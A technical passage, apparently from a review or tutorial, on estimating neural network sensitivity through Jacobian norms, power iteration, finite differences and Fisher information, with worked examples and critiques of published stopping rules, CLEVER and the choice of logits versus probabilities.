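Power iteration uses only the latest vector, whereas Lanczos uses the best combination of all the vectors so far. In the toy example, the starting vector is proportional to (1, 1, 1), and one round gives (9, 1, 1). Subtracting the first from the second leaves (8, 0, 0), which lies along the top direction, so Lanczos gives the exact norm of 3 after three passes, while power iteration gives 2.968 after the same number.

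Block Krylov methods do the same with several random starting vectors at once, which helps when many singular values are close to the largest. In 2015 Musco and Musco proved that, whatever the gaps between singular values, the number of rounds needed for a relative error of ε grows as log(n)/√ε, compared with log(n)/ε for block power iteration. The vectors in a block can go through the network as a batch, so the extra time may be small.

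If the network has few outputs, one can skip power iteration, compute J exactly, and take the largest eigenvalue of the small matrix JJᵀ, which equals ‖J‖₂².

### Stopping rules in practice

Published studies use quite different rules, and whether a rule is strict enough depends on the claim.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, study how language models amplify small changes. They use power iteration on the attention layers, which mix information between tokens, and always run 50 iterations. The Jacobian of one such layer has a row and a column for every number in every token's hidden state, so it is far too large to store. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they found that the spectral norm was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens.

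The finding that the norm is above 1 doesn't require convergence, because a single unit vector v with ‖Jv‖ > 1 proves it. The growth with the number of tokens depends on convergence, since longer texts have more directions and might need more rounds. But even with ten million directions, the gap-free bound implies that a typical 50-round estimate is at most 8% too low, which is small compared with a square-root trend over any wide range of lengths.

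A diffusion model starts from noise and generates an image in many small steps, each following a velocity computed by a network. Villagra, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models*, study a system in which a router blends the velocities from eight separately trained networks, called experts. They estimate the spectral norm of the velocity's Jacobian at each step and record the largest value. They stop after ten iterations if the last one changed the estimate by less than 0.5%, and otherwise continue for up to 20.

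This rule works well for network A above. The tenth round changes the estimate by 1%, so the run continues and reaches 9.98. But if the 99 smaller singular values are 9.5 instead of 9, the tenth round changes the estimate by only 0.07%, so the run stops at 9.54, which is 4.6% too low.

An error of that size matters here because two of the averages being compared are close. Over 1,000 images, the average was 17.07 when the router blended all eight experts, 17.48 with the best two, and 18.81 with only the best one. The first two differ by 0.41, or 2.4%. Sampling noise adds further uncertainty, since the standard deviations of about 6 imply a standard error of roughly 0.28 on that difference if the samples are independent. The evidence that blending all eight is smoother than blending two is therefore weak, at least by this measure.

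The router's weights also depend on the input, which adds a second term to the Jacobian. Villagra and colleagues report that halfway through generation this term's average norm is 923 with two experts and 1,161 with eight, so averages near 17 must leave it out. Including it could reverse the order, although the spread across samples is too large to be sure.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, use a much stricter stopping rule, a relative change of one part in a million, for image classifiers with 10 or 100 classes. They compute the Jacobian before iterating on it, so extra rounds take little compute.

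A good check for any rule is to double the number of rounds on a subset of inputs, from fresh random starts, and see whether the comparison changes. If several runs disagree, the highest value is the best estimate, since power iteration never overestimates the norm. The Frobenius norm is an upper bound. For the toy network, one round of power iteration and the exact Frobenius norm put ‖J‖₂ between 2.968 and 3.317.

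### Iterating with JVPs alone

Each step needs the VJP as well as the JVP, but the VJP is easy to leave out by mistake. If Jv is used directly as the next v, the loop estimates the largest absolute value of J's eigenvalues, which is not the largest singular value unless J is symmetric or has some other special structure. This loop runs only if J is square, as it is for an attention layer or a diffusion model's velocity.

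The matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has a spectral norm of about 10.1, although both of its eigenvalues are 1. Starting from a vector with equal components, the JVP-only loop estimates the norm as 7.81, then 1.90, then 1.48. The 51st estimate is 1.02, so more iterations make the answer worse. The correct algorithm gives 10.099 after a single round.

*Temporal Anchoring in Deepening Embedding Spaces* (Alpay, Kilictas and Alakkad, 2025) makes this mistake in its pseudocode for attention layers, which repeatedly applies a JVP, rescales the result and returns the last length it computed. The paper's routine for ordinary matrices, printed just above, correctly alternates between the matrix and its transpose.

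The error matters here because the estimate is used to check whether a layer is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two inputs closer together. Halving every entry of the example matrix makes both eigenvalues 0.5, so the JVP-only loop would eventually classify it as a contraction, even though it stretches some changes in the input fivefold.

Eigenvalues matter when the same map is applied repeatedly, because they determine whether a small change eventually grows or dies out. The spectral norm describes only a single application. Villagra and colleagues note that their norms therefore do not show whether generation is stable.

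The two quantities also behave differently under residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so change its Jacobian from J to I + J. As Jaca and colleagues point out, this shifts every eigenvalue by exactly 1, but singular values follow no such simple rule. To get the norm of a layer with its residual connection, one has to run power iteration on I + J as a whole.

### Why the product of layer norms is so loose

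Power iteration on J gives the norm at one input. Using it on each weight matrix instead gives a bound for all inputs at once. For a ReLU network with L layers,

J = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a one for every active unit and a zero for every inactive one. The D matrices stretch nothing, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so ‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖W_L‖₂ ⋯ ‖W₁‖₂. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the input.

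The norm of J reaches this bound only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. If the first layer is diag(3, 1) and the second is diag(1, 3), with all units active, the bound is 9, but J is diag(3, 3), which has a norm of 3. Five such pairs in a row give a bound of 59,049 and a norm of 243.

Luo and colleagues describe a refinement by Virmaux and Scaman that accounts for this misalignment. If the leading directions of neighboring layers were random and independent, the bound would shrink by a factor of about π at each boundary between layers, or about 10²⁴ in total for a plain chain of 50 layers. The layers of a trained network are not independent, so this only illustrates how quickly the bound can become looser with depth.

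Inactive ReLU units also loosen the bound. A network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two layers with norms of √2 each, so the bound is 2, although the slope is never steeper than 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that no choice of weights closes this gap. If every weight matrix has norm at most 1, a ReLU network with a single output can have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere only if the network is linear.

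They avoid this by replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the activations in small groups. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it never shortens a gradient. With weight matrices whose singular values all equal 1, the layer product can then be exact. A comparison of a ReLU network with a GroupSort network by their layer products would therefore largely reflect how loose the two bounds are.

The layer product may still be informative within one family of networks. Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional networks of increasing width on images with some wrong labels. The layer product, the measured norm and the test error all peaked near the width at which the networks first fit all their training data. But the layer product and the measured norm need not change by the same factor. Khromov and Singh found that training a network 65,536 units wide raised the largest measured norm 40-fold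 and the layer product only tenfold.

### What a maximum over sampled inputs can establish

Khromov and Singh asked which of the two measures is closer to the true Lipschitz constant, the largest ‖J‖₂ over the whole input domain. The largest norm at any sampled input is a lower bound on this constant, and the layer product is an upper bound. For ResNet50, the two bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. Its layer product is around 10²⁷ even before training.

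For ResNet18, they then tried to raise the lower bound by blending the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms into a million new ones. The distribution of norms shifted upward from that of ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of two.

They also built a classifier with two inputs and three classes, small enough to check thoroughly. The largest norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread densely across the whole domain, while the layer product was 389.1. The training set came within 6% of the maximum because the norm was highest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points were close to those boundaries.

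These results are strong evidence that the layer product provides almost no information about how ResNet50 behaves on realistic images. They are weaker evidence that the sampled maximum is close to the true Lipschitz constant. A million points can cover a ten-by-ten square at a spacing of about 0.01, but an ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, and a grid with only two values for each would have more than 10^45,000 points. Blends of sensitive images are also just one guess at where the norm is high. Gradient ascent on the norm would be a harder test.

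A sampled maximum is only a lower bound on a network's maximum sensitivity. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network. Some upper bounds are tighter than the layer product, but according to Khromov and Singh they take so much computation that they are limited to small datasets such as MNIST, or at most CIFAR-10. Khromov and Singh report no upper bound for vision transformers, because attention multiplies inputs by each other and so the layer product has no finite value.

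One could instead compute ‖f(x) − f(y)‖/‖x − y‖ for pairs of inputs and take the largest ratio, but this is usually worse. The ratio averages the effect of J along the line from x to y, so it cannot exceed the largest norm of J on that line. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of inputs.

CLEVER, a method that Luo and colleagues review, extrapolates a local Lipschitz constant from gradient norms sampled at random points near an input. It fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest norms and uses the upper end of that distribution as the estimate. The gradients are those of the difference between two logits, which is a single number, so each norm takes one backward pass and no power iteration. Dividing this difference at the input by the estimated constant gives the size of change that the network should withstand without switching between those two classes.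 If the fit puts the upper end too low, the network will look more robust than it is.

Two models should be compared on the same inputs, because a larger sample can only raise the maximum. Khromov and Singh used four times as many images for ResNet50 as for their vision transformer, so their two maxima are not directly comparable. Even with the same images, a higher maximum for one model doesn't prove that its Lipschitz constant is higher, since both values are only lower bounds. It does show which model has the more extreme response on those images, if power iteration has converged for both.

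## Perturbation tests with finite differences

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to add noise to an input and see how far the output moves. This takes only forward passes, so it works even with software that provides no derivatives. For one input x and K random directions:

1. Compute f(x).
2. Draw a vector v with independent standard normal entries and compute f(x + hv), where h is the step size.
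3. Record ‖f(x + hv) − f(x)‖²/h².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh v until there are K values, and average them.

When h is small, (f(x + hv) − f(x))/h is close to Jv, so the test is the input-side random projection with a finite difference in place of the JVP. Over random directions, its average is close to ‖J‖_F² and its variance is nearly the same as that of the JVP version.

### How fast the error shrinks

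For a smooth function, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + hv) − f(x) = hJv + (h²/2) q(v) + (h³/6) c(v) + …

where q(v) and c(v) are the second and third derivatives of f along v. Squaring the length and dividing by h² gives

‖Jv‖² + h Jv·q(v) + h² (‖q(v)‖²/4 + Jv·c(v)/3) + …

Replacing v with −v flips the sign of Jv but not of q(v), so the term proportional to h averages to zero. The average is therefore ‖J‖_F² plus an error of order h² (order h⁴ before dividing by h²).

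For example, f(x) = x + x² has slope 1 at zero, and the test gives 1 + 3h² on average, or 1.03 for h = 0.1. The error can be larger in a single direction, since v = 1 gives 1.21 and v = −1 gives 0.81. Using random vectors in pairs, v and −v, exactly cancels the part of the error that changes sign with v, which independent vectors cancel only on average.

*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2024) uses the same test to penalize Jacobians during training, but its Theorem 3.2 is too weak to justify the test. For noise of variance σ², the theorem equates σ²‖J‖_F² with the expected squared output change plus a remainder of order σ². This remainder can be as large as σ²‖J‖_F² itself, so dividing by σ² leaves an error that may not shrink as σ approaches zero. For well-behaved functions, the theorem would still hold if ‖J‖_F² were replaced with zero.

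The proof derives a third-order remainder, which would be enough, but then loosens it to second order in the last steps. It also assumes only one continuous derivative, while its Taylor remainder needs a stronger condition, such as a bounded second derivative. With one continuous derivative, the test still converges to ‖J‖_F² if f doesn't grow too fast far from x, but without a guaranteed rate.

None of this affects the method in practice, since Scarvelis and Solomon use a small σ and divide by σ². On a test problem with a known solution, training took about 45 minutes with the noise-based penalty, compared with two hours with exact derivatives.

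### Choosing the step size

A smaller h reduces the truncation error of the Taylor expansion but increases the effect of rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so subtracting two nearly equal outputs leaves mostly rounding error, and dividing by a small h magnifies it.

Let u be the largest relative error from rounding a number. It is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit floats and 0.004 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Suppose f has one input and one output, with values of size F and a second derivative of size M. The one-sided difference (f(x + h) − f(x))/h then has an error of up to about

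hM/2 + 2uF/h

The first term is the truncation error and the second is the rounding error. Their sum is smallest at h = 2√(uF/M).

The central difference (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/(2h) cancels the second derivative. If the third derivative has size M₃, the error is at most about h²M₃/6 + uF/h, which is smallest at h = (3uF/M₃)^(1/3). When the output, the slope and the higher derivatives all have size 1, the best steps are:

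| Format | One-sided: best step | Error | Central: best step | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.006 | 0.002% |
| bfloat16 | 0.125 | 12.5% | 0.23 | 2.6% |

These figures allow for rounding only in the final output. A real network rounds at every layer, so its errors are usually larger.

A central difference takes two forward passes per direction, which is worthwhile for a single directional derivative because it reduces the truncation error from order h to order h². It helps less with the averaged squared norm, because the error of a one-sided difference is already of order h² on average.

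The range of workable steps is narrow in bfloat16. To keep both errors of a one-sided difference below 10% in the example above, h must be between 0.078 and 0.2. With 32-bit floats, the lower limit is about a millionth. If the output is 10 instead of 1 and the derivatives stay the same, the lower limit in bfloat16 rises to 0.78, which is above the upper limit, so no step keeps both errors below 10%.

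Rounding can bias the measured norm in either direction. Just above 1, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to an input of 1 changes nothing and the measured sensitivity is zero. Near 10, the spacing is 0.0625. If a logit near 10 has slope 1 and the step is 0.01, the stored logit usually stays the same, but about 16% of the time it jumps by 0.0625, giving a measured slope of 6.25. The mean squared slope is then also 6.25, instead of 1.

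It is safest to run the test in 32-bit arithmetic, even if the model normally runs in bfloat16, and to repeat it with h halved and doubled. If the estimate barely changes, h is probably in the workable range.

### Finite differences in place of JVPs

Automatic differentiation doesn't require choosing h, but computing JVPs in large transformers has been awkward. The attention layers compare every token with every other, which produces an N × N matrix of scores for N tokens. At N = 30,000, that is 900 million scores per attention head, or 1.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. FlashAttention, a widely used GPU program, avoids storing this matrix by working through it in small tiles. It is a "fused kernel", a single hand-written program that does several operations. Automatic differentiation doesn't work on the operations inside such a program, so the kernel's developers have to supply the derivative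 rules. The standard version has a rule for the backward pass but none for JVPs.

The missing rule is not complicated. For queries Q, keys K and values V, attention computes S = QKᵀ/√d, P = softmax(S) and O = PV, where d is the number of entries in each query. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives the JVP, with dots for rates of change:

Ṡ = (Q̇Kᵀ + QK̇ᵀ)/√d
Ȯ = PV̇ + (P ⊙ Ṡ)V − a ⊙ O

Here ⊙ is the entrywise product, and a contains the average of each token's row of Ṡ, weighted by P. A kernel can accumulate all of this tile by tile, as FlashAttention does for O. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) reports that an attention JVP takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. This fits the formulas, which require four large matrix products in addition to the usual two.

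Demand for such kernels comes mostly from image and video generation. MeanFlow models generate an image in one or a few large steps by predicting the average velocity over each step. Their training target contains a JVP that must be computed at every training step, so some developers have turned to finite differences.

*Transition Models* (2025) calls the JVP a fundamental obstacle to training at scale because it works with neither FlashAttention nor FSDP, a system that splits a model's weights across GPUs. (The paper attributes this to backward-mode differentiation, but a JVP uses forward mode, and FlashAttention supports only backward mode.) It replaces the JVP with a finite-difference estimate that is about twice as fast. *MeanFlowNFT* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses finite differences, and *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) says the field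 has converged on them.

Papers differ on how to compute JVPs through attention. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) built JVPs into a FlashAttention-2 kernel and made them work with FSDP by passing the rates of change from layer to layer. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) found that PyTorch's plain "math" version of attention supports JVPs and is sufficient for image generation, and that FSDP works if one applies the JVP inside the modules that FSDP splits up. *Channel Match* (2026) uses a custom kernel for 30,000 tokens, where the naive JVP runs out of memory.

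The most useful evidence on accuracy comes from *Efficient JPEG Restoration in the Wavelet Domain via Mean Flows* (2026), which compares finite differences with the exact JVP in a 65-million-parameter network:

| Step | Error, one-sided | Error, central |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 27% | 15% |
| 0.003 | 49% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 206% | 125% |

The paper notes that bfloat16 rounding affects smaller steps more. For a smooth function and exact arithmetic, a tenfold larger step should multiply the central-difference error by 100, but here the error grew only about eightfold. Either rounding already mattered at the smallest step, or the larger steps were too long for the Taylor expansion to be accurate. The training loss changed by less than a millionth at the smallest step, so checking the loss would not have revealed the problem.

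At the largest one-sided step, the error and the reported angle between the two vectors imply that the finite difference was about 2.7 times as long as the true JVP. A Jacobian norm computed this way would be too large by a similar factor. Finite differences were 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast as the exact JVP. Computing the exact JVP in segments reduced its memory use from 15.75 to 6.16 gigabytes, close to the 5.63 gigabytes for finite differences. The final model therefore uses exact JVPs.

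Measuring a trained network's sensitivity is easier than training with JVPs. Output-side random projections need only VJPs, so they work with standard FlashAttention. Power iteration needs JVPs, but for a one-off measurement on texts of moderate length, one can switch to plain attention and accept the extra memory use.

### What a finite step measures

A large step can be appropriate, because the effect of a finite change can matter more than the derivative. For example, f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) has a slope of 1 + 10 = 11 at zero. But a step of 2π/100, about 0.063, takes the sine through one full cycle, so the output changes by exactly the size of the step and the finite-difference slope is 1.

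With Gaussian noise instead of a single step, the root-mean-square estimate falls gradually from one value to the other:

| Noise size h | Estimated sensitivity at zero |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.95 |
| 0.01 | 7.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The function g(x) = 5x has a sensitivity of 5 at every noise size h. It is less sensitive than f when measured by the derivative or at h = 0.01, but more sensitive at h = 0.1. Both rankings are correct, because the ripple in f matters for changes of a thousandth but hardly at all for changes of a tenth. So h should match the size of the changes one cares about, and any comparison should state the h used.

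For a ReLU network, there is no truncation error as long as x + hv stays in the same linear region as x. Walker and colleagues use this property to justify using small perturbations to penalize the Jacobian. If the step crosses into another region, the output change reflects the average of the Jacobians along the step, weighted by the distance covered in each region.

In the toy network with Jacobian diag(3, 1, 1), suppose the third input is 0.1 and the step reduces it by 0.3. The third logit falls only from 0.1 to zero, so the finite difference is 1/3 instead of 1. If the third input starts at −0.1 and rises by 0.3, the derivative is zero but the finite difference is 2/3. A finite step can therefore detect a response that the derivative at x misses.

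For a single input, these crossings become very rare once h is much smaller than the distance to the nearest boundary. But across many inputs, the share lying within about h of a boundary is roughly proportional to h, so the error in an average over inputs shrinks only in proportion to h, rather than h² as it would for a smooth function. Scarvelis and Solomon used ELU, a smoother activation, instead of ReLU and found differentiable activations crucial for accurate solutions.

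### Comparing networks by their response to noise

In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020), Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran used a perturbation test to compare image classifiers. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel value, averaged the resulting changes over all the logits, and took the variance of this average over test images and noise. They called this variance S.

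S differs from the squared Frobenius norm because it averages the logit changes before squaring them. If one logit rises by 1 and another falls by 1, the changes cancel. For small noise and K classes, S is about the noise variance times the mean of ‖Jᵀ1‖²/K², where 1 is the vector of all ones. This amounts to a random-sign projection with every sign fixed at +1. If the rows of J are unrelated to each other, S is still proportional to ‖J‖_F² on average. But in the ideal cross-entropy classifier that Walker and colleagues describe, the rows sum to zero, so S would be zero however large the Jacobian. S measures only the shift common to all logits, which has no effect on the probabilities.

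In most experiments, Forouzesh and colleagues trained networks on only 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, so that the training loss could approach zero, and tested them on the full test set. They varied the width, depth, initialization and type of network, and averaged over ten runs. Across several popular convolutional architectures, the logarithms of S and the test loss had a correlation of 0.97. Convolutional layers, batch normalization, dropout and max-pooling lowered both S and the test loss.

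They also derived a formula for S in untrained fully connected networks with random weights. It gives about the same value for a network with four layers of 500 units as for one with five layers of 165. After training, the two networks also matched in S and test loss.

The correlation was weaker in a comparison of VGG and ResNet networks with test accuracies of up to 87%:

| Measure | Correlation with test loss | Seconds to compute |
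|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm of the probabilities | 0.12 | 1.17 |
| Jacobian norm of the logits | 0.41 | 1.17 |
| S on the probabilities | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| S on the logits | 0.65 | 0.09 |

Forouzesh and colleagues attribute the advantage of logits to the softmax, whose derivative nearly vanishes when a network is confident. S was faster to compute partly because it needs no backward passes. Random projections would narrow the difference in time.

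However, a network with a low test loss can still have a high error rate. Among small networks trained on MNIST, S had a correlation of 0.96 with the test loss but −0.76 with the classification error, so the less sensitive networks tended to make more mistakes. After temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to make the probabilities better match the accuracy, the correlation with the error was 0.09. S therefore did not help identify the most accurate of these networks. The 0.97 in the main experiment may also be due in large part to the very wide range of output scales, since dividing all the logits by a constant lowers both the loss and S.

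### The dispute over CLEVER

The CLEVER score estimates a network's robustness from gradient norms at random points near an input. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) objects that a function can change a great deal even if its gradient is zero at almost every point.

The counterexample puts a staircase function that rounds each input up to a multiple of 1/255 in front of an ordinary network. The combined network is about as easy to fool as the original. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the sampled gradients are all zero and the network gets an extremely high CLEVER robustness score.

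CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, so Goodfellow replaces the staircase's jumps with steep ramps, which can be so narrow that random samples almost never land on them. In the paper's illustration, each ramp is a fifth as wide as a step. At that width, about 30,000 of an ImageNet classifier's 150,528 inputs would be on a ramp in a typical sample, each with five times its original slope. The gradient norm would then be about √5 times its original value, and the network would look less robust. With this many inputs, the example works only if the ramps are so extraordinarily narrow that hardly any sample has even one input on a ramp.

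Goodfellow's other argument applies even without ramps. On a digital computer, every non-constant function changes in discrete steps, and units inside a network can saturate until their gradients round to zero. CLEVER's output does not show when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network works. They compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which avoids the rounding problems of finite differences, and they use logits, so a saturated softmax does not matter. They keep any staircase function in the forward pass but treat it as the identity in the backward pass.

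They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two transformations that block gradients: JPEG compression and reducing each color channel from eight bits to three. When the target was the most likely wrong class, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.115 with JPEG compression and 0.102 with the reduced color channels. The transformations therefore did not make the network look more robust.

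This answers the objection only when the designer knows about the staircase. Automatic differentiation does not by itself solve the problem of an unnoticed one, because the exact derivative of a staircase is also zero. Similarly, using logits avoids saturation at the output but not inside the network, so the warning about silent failure still applies.

A perturbation test with noise of 0.01 would work on this particular staircase even if the tester didn't know it was there, because the noise typically spans more than two steps. The test is a useful check on CLEVER but cannot replace it, because it averages over random directions, while CLEVER is meant to bound the worst one.

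### Perturbing text

A small change to an image gives another image, but adding noise to text embeddings almost always gives vectors that match no token, so no user could type the resulting input. The test still measures the network's sensitivity to changes in its embeddings, and for small noise it approximates the Jacobian norm.

The alternative is to replace one token with another and record the change in the output. Every perturbed input is then a real text, but the step size cannot be reduced, so the result need not resemble the derivative. Suppose two tokens have one-number embeddings of −1 and 1, and the output is tanh(5x). The slope at both tokens is about 0.0009, so small embedding noise has almost no effect, yet replacing one token with the other changes the output by about 2.

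There are also too many possible substitutions to test every one. For the largest K2-Horizon model, a text as long as its training sequences has about 2 billion variants that differ in a single token. Derivatives can narrow the search. For one output number, a single VJP gives the gradient g at every position, and g·(e_b − e_a) estimates how much the output changes when a token with embedding e_b replaces one with embedding e_a. This estimate can be badly wrong over the distance between two embeddings, as the tanh example shows, so each substitution chosen this way still needs its own forward pass.

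An average over substitutions also depends on which substitutions it includes. Random tokens mostly produce nonsense, while near-synonyms test whether the output is stable when the meaning hardly changes. Replacing "now" with "not" may reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case an accurate model's output should change substantially. Comparing two models on this measure requires using the same substitutions for both. If their vocabularies differ, replacing whole words is better than replacing tokens.

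## Choosing the output: logits, probabilities, loss or divergence

For the same classifier at the same input, the Jacobian norm of the logits can be hundreds of times that of the probabilities. One could also differentiate the loss, or measure the divergence between the predictions before and after a small input change. All these measures come from the logit Jacobian J and the probabilities p, so deriving them together is easiest.

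### How the candidates are related

Let g_i be row i of J, the gradient of logit i with respect to the input. Let μ = Σ_k p_k g_k be the average of these gradients, weighted by the probabilities.

Differentiating the softmax gives ∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i(1 − p_i), and ∂p_i/∂z_k = −p_i p_k for any other class k. In matrix form this is S = diag(p) − ppᵀ. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities is SJ, and its i-th row is p_i(g_i − μ).

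The usual training loss is the cross-entropy L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y is the one-hot vector for y. The gradient with respect to the input is therefore Jᵀ(p − e_y) = μ − g_y. Varga and colleagues use this identity to show that double backpropagation, which penalizes this gradient, constrains one projection of the logit Jacobian.

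The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a small input change δ moves the logits by Δz ≈ Jδ, the divergence of the new prediction from the old one is

log Σ exp(z_k + Δz_k) − log Σ exp(z_k) − p·Δz

The first derivative of log Σ exp(z_k) is p, so the first-order terms cancel. The second derivative is S, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ ΔzᵀSΔz ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = JᵀSJ

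F is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses its largest eigenvalue to measure worst-case sensitivity. For random noise with variance ε in each input, the expected divergence is about ½ε tr(F), so the counterpart of the Frobenius norm is √tr(F), which we call the Fisher norm.

Random projections and power iteration, described in earlier sections, also work for F when applied to the outputs 2√p_i instead of the logits. The Jacobian A of these outputs has rows √p_i(g_i − μ), so AᵀA = F. Another unbiased estimate of tr(F) is the squared length of the loss gradient for a label sampled from the model's own probabilities.

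### The case of two classes

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the logit difference m = z₁ − z₂. If p is the probability of class 1, the formulas reduce to:

- The probability Jacobian has rows p(1 − p)∇m and −p(1 − p)∇m.
- The loss gradient has length ‖∇m‖ times the probability of the wrong class.
- F = p(1 − p)∇m∇mᵀ, so the Fisher norm is √(p(1 − p)) ‖∇m‖.

All three are the same gradient with different weights:

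| Probability of the correct class | Weight for probabilities | Weight for loss | Weight for Fisher norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0995 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.0995 |

(The Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian has an extra factor of √2, because there are two rows.)

Only the loss gradient distinguishes a confident correct prediction from a confident mistake. The probability gradient and the Fisher norm are small in both cases, though the Fisher norm shrinks much more slowly as confidence grows. Logit gradients are not scaled down by confidence in this way, but they have a different problem.

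### Why raw logits need centering

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, even if that number depends on the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can therefore add any function a(x) to all the logits without changing the probabilities, the loss or the loss gradient. This adds ∇a to every row of the logit Jacobian J, which can change J greatly. In the formulas above, ∇a cancels from every difference g_i − μ.

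*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. Altering the network in this way radically changed the heatmap of image regions behind a prediction when it was computed from logits, but not when it was computed from probabilities.

The raw Jacobian norm of the logits can rank two networks in the wrong order, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose network A has one input x and logits 5x and 4x, while network B has the same input and logits x and −x. The raw Jacobian norm is √41 ≈ 6.4 for A and √2 ≈ 1.4 for B. But the logit difference, which determines the predictions, is x for A and 2x for B, so it is twice as sensitive to the input in B.

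The remedy is to subtract the mean logit from every logit before differentiating. This replaces each g_i with g_i − ḡ, where ḡ is the unweighted mean of the gradients. The centered norm is 0.71 for A and still 1.41 for B. No choice of a(x) affects it, and it is the smallest norm that any choice of a(x) could produce. (It also removes exactly the common shift that Forouzesh and colleagues' S measures.)

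Centering takes almost no extra computation. In a random projection, one only needs to subtract the mean of u's entries from u before the backward pass. For a language model, one can subtract the mean row of W_U from every row once.

Logit differences are another way to remove the common part. They are closely related to centering, because

Σ_i ‖g_i − ḡ‖² = (1/C) Σ_{i<j} ‖g_i − g_j‖²

The squared centered norm gives every pair of classes the same weight, 1/C. The squared Fisher norm is also a sum over pairs, but it weights each pair by p_i p_j, so it mostly reflects the classes to which the model assigns substantial probability.

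For the toy network with J = diag(3, 1, 1), the input (1, 1, 1) gives logits of 3, 1 and 1 and probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The candidates then compare as follows:

| Output | Squared norm | Norm for the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | Σ ‖g_i‖² | 3.32 |
| Centered logits | Σ ‖g_i − ḡ‖² | 2.71 |
| Fisher norm | Σ p_i ‖g_i − μ‖² | 1.30 |
| Probabilities | Σ p_i² ‖g_i − μ‖² | 0.64 |
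| Loss, first class correct | ‖g₁ − μ‖² | 0.66 |
| Loss, second class correct | ‖g₂ − μ‖² | 2.53 |

The size of the common part in a real network depends partly on initialization. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, p − e_y, sums to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the last layer's weight rows. Weight decay shrinks this average, and optimizers such as Adam can change it. Two networks that make similar predictions may still have different raw norms just because one started with larger weights.

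The common part, a(x), can still be meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the logits as defining a joint density of inputs and labels, proportional to exp(z_y). Adding a(x) to every logit changes the image's density under the model, but not the label the model assigns to it. Raw logit gradients may therefore be informative about this implicit density, which is distinct from the classifier's sensitivity.

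### The disagreement between Novak and Varga

Novak and colleagues, who used probabilities, say in a footnote that the norm of the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well, but they don't show the results. Varga and colleagues concluded the opposite for training penalties, that it is better to penalize the Jacobian of the logits. They trained a small convolutional network on 2,000 MNIST images, ten times per penalty:

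| Penalty | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.39% | 0.11 |
| Probability Jacobian, exact | 97.63% | 0.15 |
| Logit Jacobian, exact | 97.76% | 0.13 |
| Logit Jacobian, one random projection | 97.79% | 0.12 |
| Loss gradient | 97.89% | 0.12 |

(The first and last rows come from a separate experiment on the same task.)

The three middle rows can be compared directly. Among them, only the difference between the random projection of the logits and the exact probability Jacobian is statistically significant. The two exact penalties differ by 0.13 percentage points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images, which is not significant.

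They also tuned the two penalties over different ranges. They tried weights only up to 1 for the probability Jacobian, but up to 100 for the loss gradient, where the best was 50. On a training example that the network classifies correctly and confidently, the two penalties have similar sizes, because the correct class's row of the probability Jacobian SJ is −p_y times the loss gradient. The best weight for the probability Jacobian was therefore probably far above 1, and this penalty may have done worse because it was too weak.

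Varga and colleagues have a plausible theoretical reason to prefer logits, since the softmax makes the penalty's own gradients vanish. A network can also reduce a penalty on the probability Jacobian by becoming more confident, without making its logits any smoother.

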